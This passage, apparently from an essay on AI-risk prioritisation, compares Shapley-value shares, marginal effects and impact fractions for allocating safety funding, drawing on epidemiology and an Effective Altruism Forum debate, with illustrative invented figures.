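| Today | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| After R has gone | 0.03 | 0.08 | – |
| After M has gone | – | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| After U has gone | 0.07 | – | 0.20 |

(All figures are invented, in percentage points of risk.)

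Ending the race first would cut the value of the misuse project by two-thirds, from 0.24 to 0.08 points. Solving misalignment first would make the misuse project three times as valuable as the competitive pressure project. A funder would therefore need to recalculate after each big success. The Shapley values for the original table, however, would stay at 5.33, 1.83 and 2.83.

Suppose a funder has a larger budget, enough for ten projects of this size, and each further project on a cause removes the same amount as the first. Dividing the money in proportion to the Shapley values would lower the risk by 1.6 points, while spending it all on competitive pressure would halve that cause and lower the risk by 3 points. In reality, the first projects on a problem usually achieve more than later ones, which is a reason to spread the money. But the funder would still have to compare what the next project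 on each cause would achieve, and the shares don't contain that information.

Computing marginal effects also takes fewer entries from the risk table. The slopes at t = 1 depend only on today's risk and the risk after removing each cause alone, the entries a panel would find easiest to estimate. An analyst might skip the table and ask experts directly how much a given treaty or research programme would lower the risk.

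The three-project calculation is fragile because it assumes that risk changes linearly. This assumption is exact if a 5% reduction means competitive pressure disappears in 5% of possible futures, but it may be wrong if the race is 5% less intense in every future. If the risk from competition grows with the square of its intensity, a 5% cut prevents 0.59 points instead of 0.30. If the risk grows with the square root, so that most of the harm comes from the first bit of rivalry, the same cut prevents only 0.15 points, and the misuse project is the best of the three. Nobody knows which curve is right for AI companies, and a funder choosing between these projects would learn more from studying that question than from refining the shares.

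### When small steps mislead

The three projects together would lower the risk by 0.61 points, almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, 0.62. Complete removals of the same three causes had effects that summed to 17 points when there were only 10 to remove. The difference is easy to see if we write out the fall in risk when M, U and R shrink by the fractions a, b and c:

fall in risk = 8a + 3b + 6c − ab − 5ac − 2bc + abc

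The first three terms are the separate effects, and the rest correct for double counting. If the fractions are as small as 1%, 8% and 5%, the product of any two is at most 0.4%. The separate effects of small projects therefore add up to nearly their combined effect, which leaves little of the discrepancy that led people to use Shapley values.

For large changes, the corrections matter, and ranking projects one at a time can give badly wrong results when causes substitute for each other. In the earlier example, companies A and B create 5 and 4 points of risk alone and 6 together. The slope for A is 2 while B is active, so a 10% reduction in A's danger prevents 0.2 points. If B stopped, the same reduction would prevent 0.5. A's Shapley value of 3.5 overstates the effect of a small project today, whereas misalignment's Shapley value of 5.33 understates the effect of a small project to reduce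 misalignment.

The extreme case is the earlier pair of AI projects, each of which would cause a catastrophe if the other didn't. Both projects have a marginal effect of zero today, so a funder who ranked them individually by marginal effect would pay to stop neither, although stopping both would prevent the catastrophe. Shapley values give each project half the risk, which at least draws attention to the problem. To find out whether stopping both is worth the cost, the funder has to evaluate the two actions together.

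### Impact fractions

Epidemiologists measure the effect of a partial removal with the impact fraction:

impact fraction = [current risk − risk after the intervention] / current risk

If the intervention removes one cause completely, the impact fraction is the ordinary attributable fraction. For the three AI projects, the impact fractions are 0.8%, 2.4% and 3.0%.

*Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* warns that attributable fractions overstate what interventions can achieve, for two reasons. Governments can rarely eliminate a risk factor, and people who lose one may not become as healthy as those who never had it. Former smokers, for example, can remain at higher risk than people who never smoked. The second reason also applies to AI, because a treaty that ended the AI race wouldn't repair the systems that companies had already trained in a hurry.

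Ferguson and O'Connell consider a national walking campaign that makes physical inactivity 20% less common and affects no other risk factor. In simulated data modelled on INTERSTROKE, the stroke study described earlier, the campaign would prevent 6.7% of strokes. They add that this figure may be too high in the short term, because new walkers still have the damage from their inactive years.

A planner with only average attributable fractions would probably have predicted a smaller effect. Inactivity's average fraction was 19.5% in the real data on ischaemic stroke, and a fifth of that is 3.9%. The two data sets differ, so the comparison is rough. But averaging would tend to lower the prediction in either one, because it includes removal orders in which other measures have already prevented some of the strokes.

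These figures cast doubt on Eide and Gefeller's idea that average fractions help in selecting preventive strategies. Eide asks in his thesis which strategy would have the largest effect and which factors should get priority in legislation. Researchers can use sequential fractions to answer such questions when the stages of a programme follow a known order. In one of Ferguson and O'Connell's examples, eliminating diabetes would prevent a further 2.3% of strokes in a population that had already eliminated smoking and high blood pressure. The average fraction for diabetes among these three factors is 3.9%, which would overstate the benefit for a health service that had already dealt with the other two.

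Eide's thesis also considers partial elimination and lets the effect of an intervention depend on when it begins. Timing matters for AI because a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate prevents nothing during those years. Average fractions do not account for timing or partial success.

Average attributable fractions may still be useful for rough screening. With n causes, a given cause is removed first in 1/n of the possible orders, and its contribution in those orders is its full attributable fraction. If adding a cause never lowers the risk, the attributable fraction can't be more than n times the average fraction. A cause with an average fraction of 1% on a list of three has an attributable fraction of at most 3%, so a planner could safely drop it unless it was very cheap to reduce. With ten causes, the limit is 10%, which rules out much less.

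### Alice, Bob and the Effective Altruism Forum

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing as much good as possible with limited money, have argued about a similar question, how to measure what a donor achieves. Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019) compares two measures, the donor's counterfactual impact and the donor's Shapley value. Counterfactual impact is the value of the world with the donor minus its value without the donor, the same subtraction as in an attributable fraction.

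In his first example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can fund a joint project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that costs $1,000 and produces 10.

| Choice | Total good | Counterfactual impact of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fund the joint project | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Each funds a separate project | 20 | 10 | 10 |

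Each donor has a higher counterfactual impact with the joint project, because it would have failed if either had withdrawn, but the world is worse off than with the separate projects. Donors who wanted a high Shapley value would choose the separate projects. Sempere concludes that the community will get the most good for its money if everyone maximises Shapley value per dollar, and he offers an informal proof.

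The example is weaker than it seems because the bad outcome arises only if each donor expects the other to choose the joint project. If Bob funds a separate project, Alice's $1,000 achieves nothing in the joint one, so she would fund a separate project too if she cared about counterfactual impact. Suppose instead that Bob has already paid his half of the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can now add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding something else. If she still compares Shapley values, 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the alternative, she will wrongly choose the alternative.

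In the comments on David Manheim's post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, Toby Crisford objected that Shapley values give the wrong answer when other people's decisions are "already set in stone". Manheim agreed with Toby Ord's earlier suggestion to use them only while the others' decisions are still "live". Vasco Grilo added that Shapley and counterfactual values are equal when only one agent has a live decision, so Shapley values mislead only people who miscount the agents. Crisford replied that counterfactual reasoning doesn't mislead anyone either, provided they get the probabilities of other people's choices right. Both are correct, but Grilo's defence makes Shapley values much less appealing, because an agent who has to predict what others will do before calculating them can use that prediction to choose the action with the better result.

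Manheim's own example was the three Western vaccines against Covid-19 that regulators approved in December 2020. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success. Each team then has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. If every team justified its budget by that figure, the three would together claim only 37.5% of a vaccine's value, although the chance of at least one vaccine is 87.5%. Manheim feared that funders reasoning this way might pay for none of them. Crisford answered that 12.5% is right only if the other two teams are certain to go ahead. If they might all drop out for the same reason, each team's expected contribution is larger. The first team adds 50 percentage points to the chance of a vaccine, the second 25 and the third 12.5.

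Crisford then gave numbers that count against Sempere's general claim. Success is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2.

| Teams that try | Expected value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

One or two teams should try, but not three. Crisford at first miscalculated the Shapley values, and Grilo corrected him with a formula. For N teams that each have a probability p of success, a prize V and a cost c:

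Shapley value of each team = V × [1 − (1 − p)^N] / N − c

With three teams, this comes to 1/3, which is positive, so every team that follows its Shapley value goes ahead. Together they produce 1 unit instead of 2.

Grilo replied that a positive value shows only that trying is better than doing nothing, and that a team should compare its Shapley value per unit of cost, here 7/6 or about 1.17, with its other options. This doesn't solve the problem, because if each team could produce 1.1 units of value per unit of cost elsewhere, all three would still work on the vaccine, even though the third team's 2 units of spending would add only 1 unit of expected value there and 2.2 elsewhere. Crisford's own solution was for teams with the same goals to agree on how many should try.

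Another commenter argued that Shapley values are only a way to assign credit. The agents' values sum to the total good, so anyone who wants to maximise the sum can maximise the total directly. Someone who maximises only their own value might do redundant work for the credit. Manheim, who had called the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperation, then agreed that it was "the wrong tool" and edited his post. He still objected that telling people to model counterfactuals better doesn't explain how they should cooperate. His objection seems fair, since a donor can't predict what another donor will do if that donor is waiting to see what the first does.

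### Credit among agents, shares among causes

The Forum debate is about agents such as Alice and Bob, who can agree to fund separate projects and might resent getting too little credit. Causes of AI risk, such as misalignment and competitive pressure, can't make decisions or respond to rewards. A donor who weakens competitive pressure by 5% hasn't earned the 2.83 points assigned to that cause. Even if Sempere were right that donors should maximise their Shapley values, it wouldn't follow that they should divide a safety budget 53%, 18% and 28% among three causes.

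Sempere doesn't recommend funding whoever has the largest Shapley value. In an example with made-up figures, an Indian state of 10 million people spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of them. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, which raise the rate to 35%. The state's Shapley value is 3.25 million vaccinations and the charity's is 250,000. Dividing each one's spending by its Shapley value gives a cost per vaccination of $18.46 for the state and $0.40 for the charity.

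The $0.40 figure depends on how Sempere counts the agents. If the state is counted as ten organisations that are all necessary, the charity's Shapley value falls to about 45,000 vaccinations and the cost of each rises to $2.20. The charity still comes out ahead, which Sempere found curious. But the reminders add 500,000 vaccinations, at $0.20 each, however many organisations make up the state. A donor deciding whether to pay for the reminders should use the $0.20 figure, provided the state's programme will go ahead anyway.

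Judging who is responsible for harm is different from choosing how to prevent it. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and release it to the public. The first release does 10 million units of damage and the others add nothing. If any one of the ten had not released a copy, the damage would still have happened, so each person's counterfactual impact is zero. The Shapley value makes each responsible for 1 million units. This is a sensible way to divide a fine, but it is a poor guide for a regulator who can stop only one of them, because stopping one person would not reduce the damage.

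### Where shares help

Shares are most useful for dividing a bill. Suppose an insurer covers the risk from companies A and B at $1 million per point, or $6 million in total. Charging each company for the risk that would disappear without it would raise $2 million from A and $1 million from B, leaving half the cost unpaid. Charging them according to their Shapley values would raise the full $6 million, with $3.5 million from A and $2.5 million from B.

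Premiums also affect behaviour, and dividing them by shares can weaken a company's incentive to reduce risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a developer's misaligned system and a cloud provider's failed monitoring. The risk is 6 points, priced at $1 million a point, so each company pays $3 million. If the developer makes its system 10% less dangerous, the risk falls by 0.6 points, which is worth $600,000 to the insurer. The developer saves only $300,000, because the provider's premium also falls by $300,000. The developer would therefore turn down the improvement if it cost $400,000. Charging each company for its full effect would correct the incentive but collect $12 million for a $6 million risk. A legislature that divided liability by Shapley values might need safety standards as well.

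Assigning credit raises the same accounting problem, though no premiums are involved. In another of Sempere's examples, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets, which persuades the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. The counterfactual impacts are $1.2 million and $400,000, which sum to more than the $1.4 million spent on nets. The Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000, which sum to exactly $1.4 million. If both foundations published their Shapley values, a reader could add them up without counting any nets twice.

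Funders of AI safety could use shares to divide credit or costs after choosing their projects by another method. Suppose one funder could end competitive pressure in the AI example and another could end misuse. Separately, their programmes would lower the risk by 6 and 3 points, but together they would lower it by only 7. The funders should first compare the cost of the second programme with the one point it adds to the first. If they decide to run both, the programmes' Shapley values are 5 and 2 points, and the funders could split the credit or the cost in that ratio. These values divide the 7 points that the two programmes would prevent, starting from the present, so they don't depend on imagining a world without misalignment.
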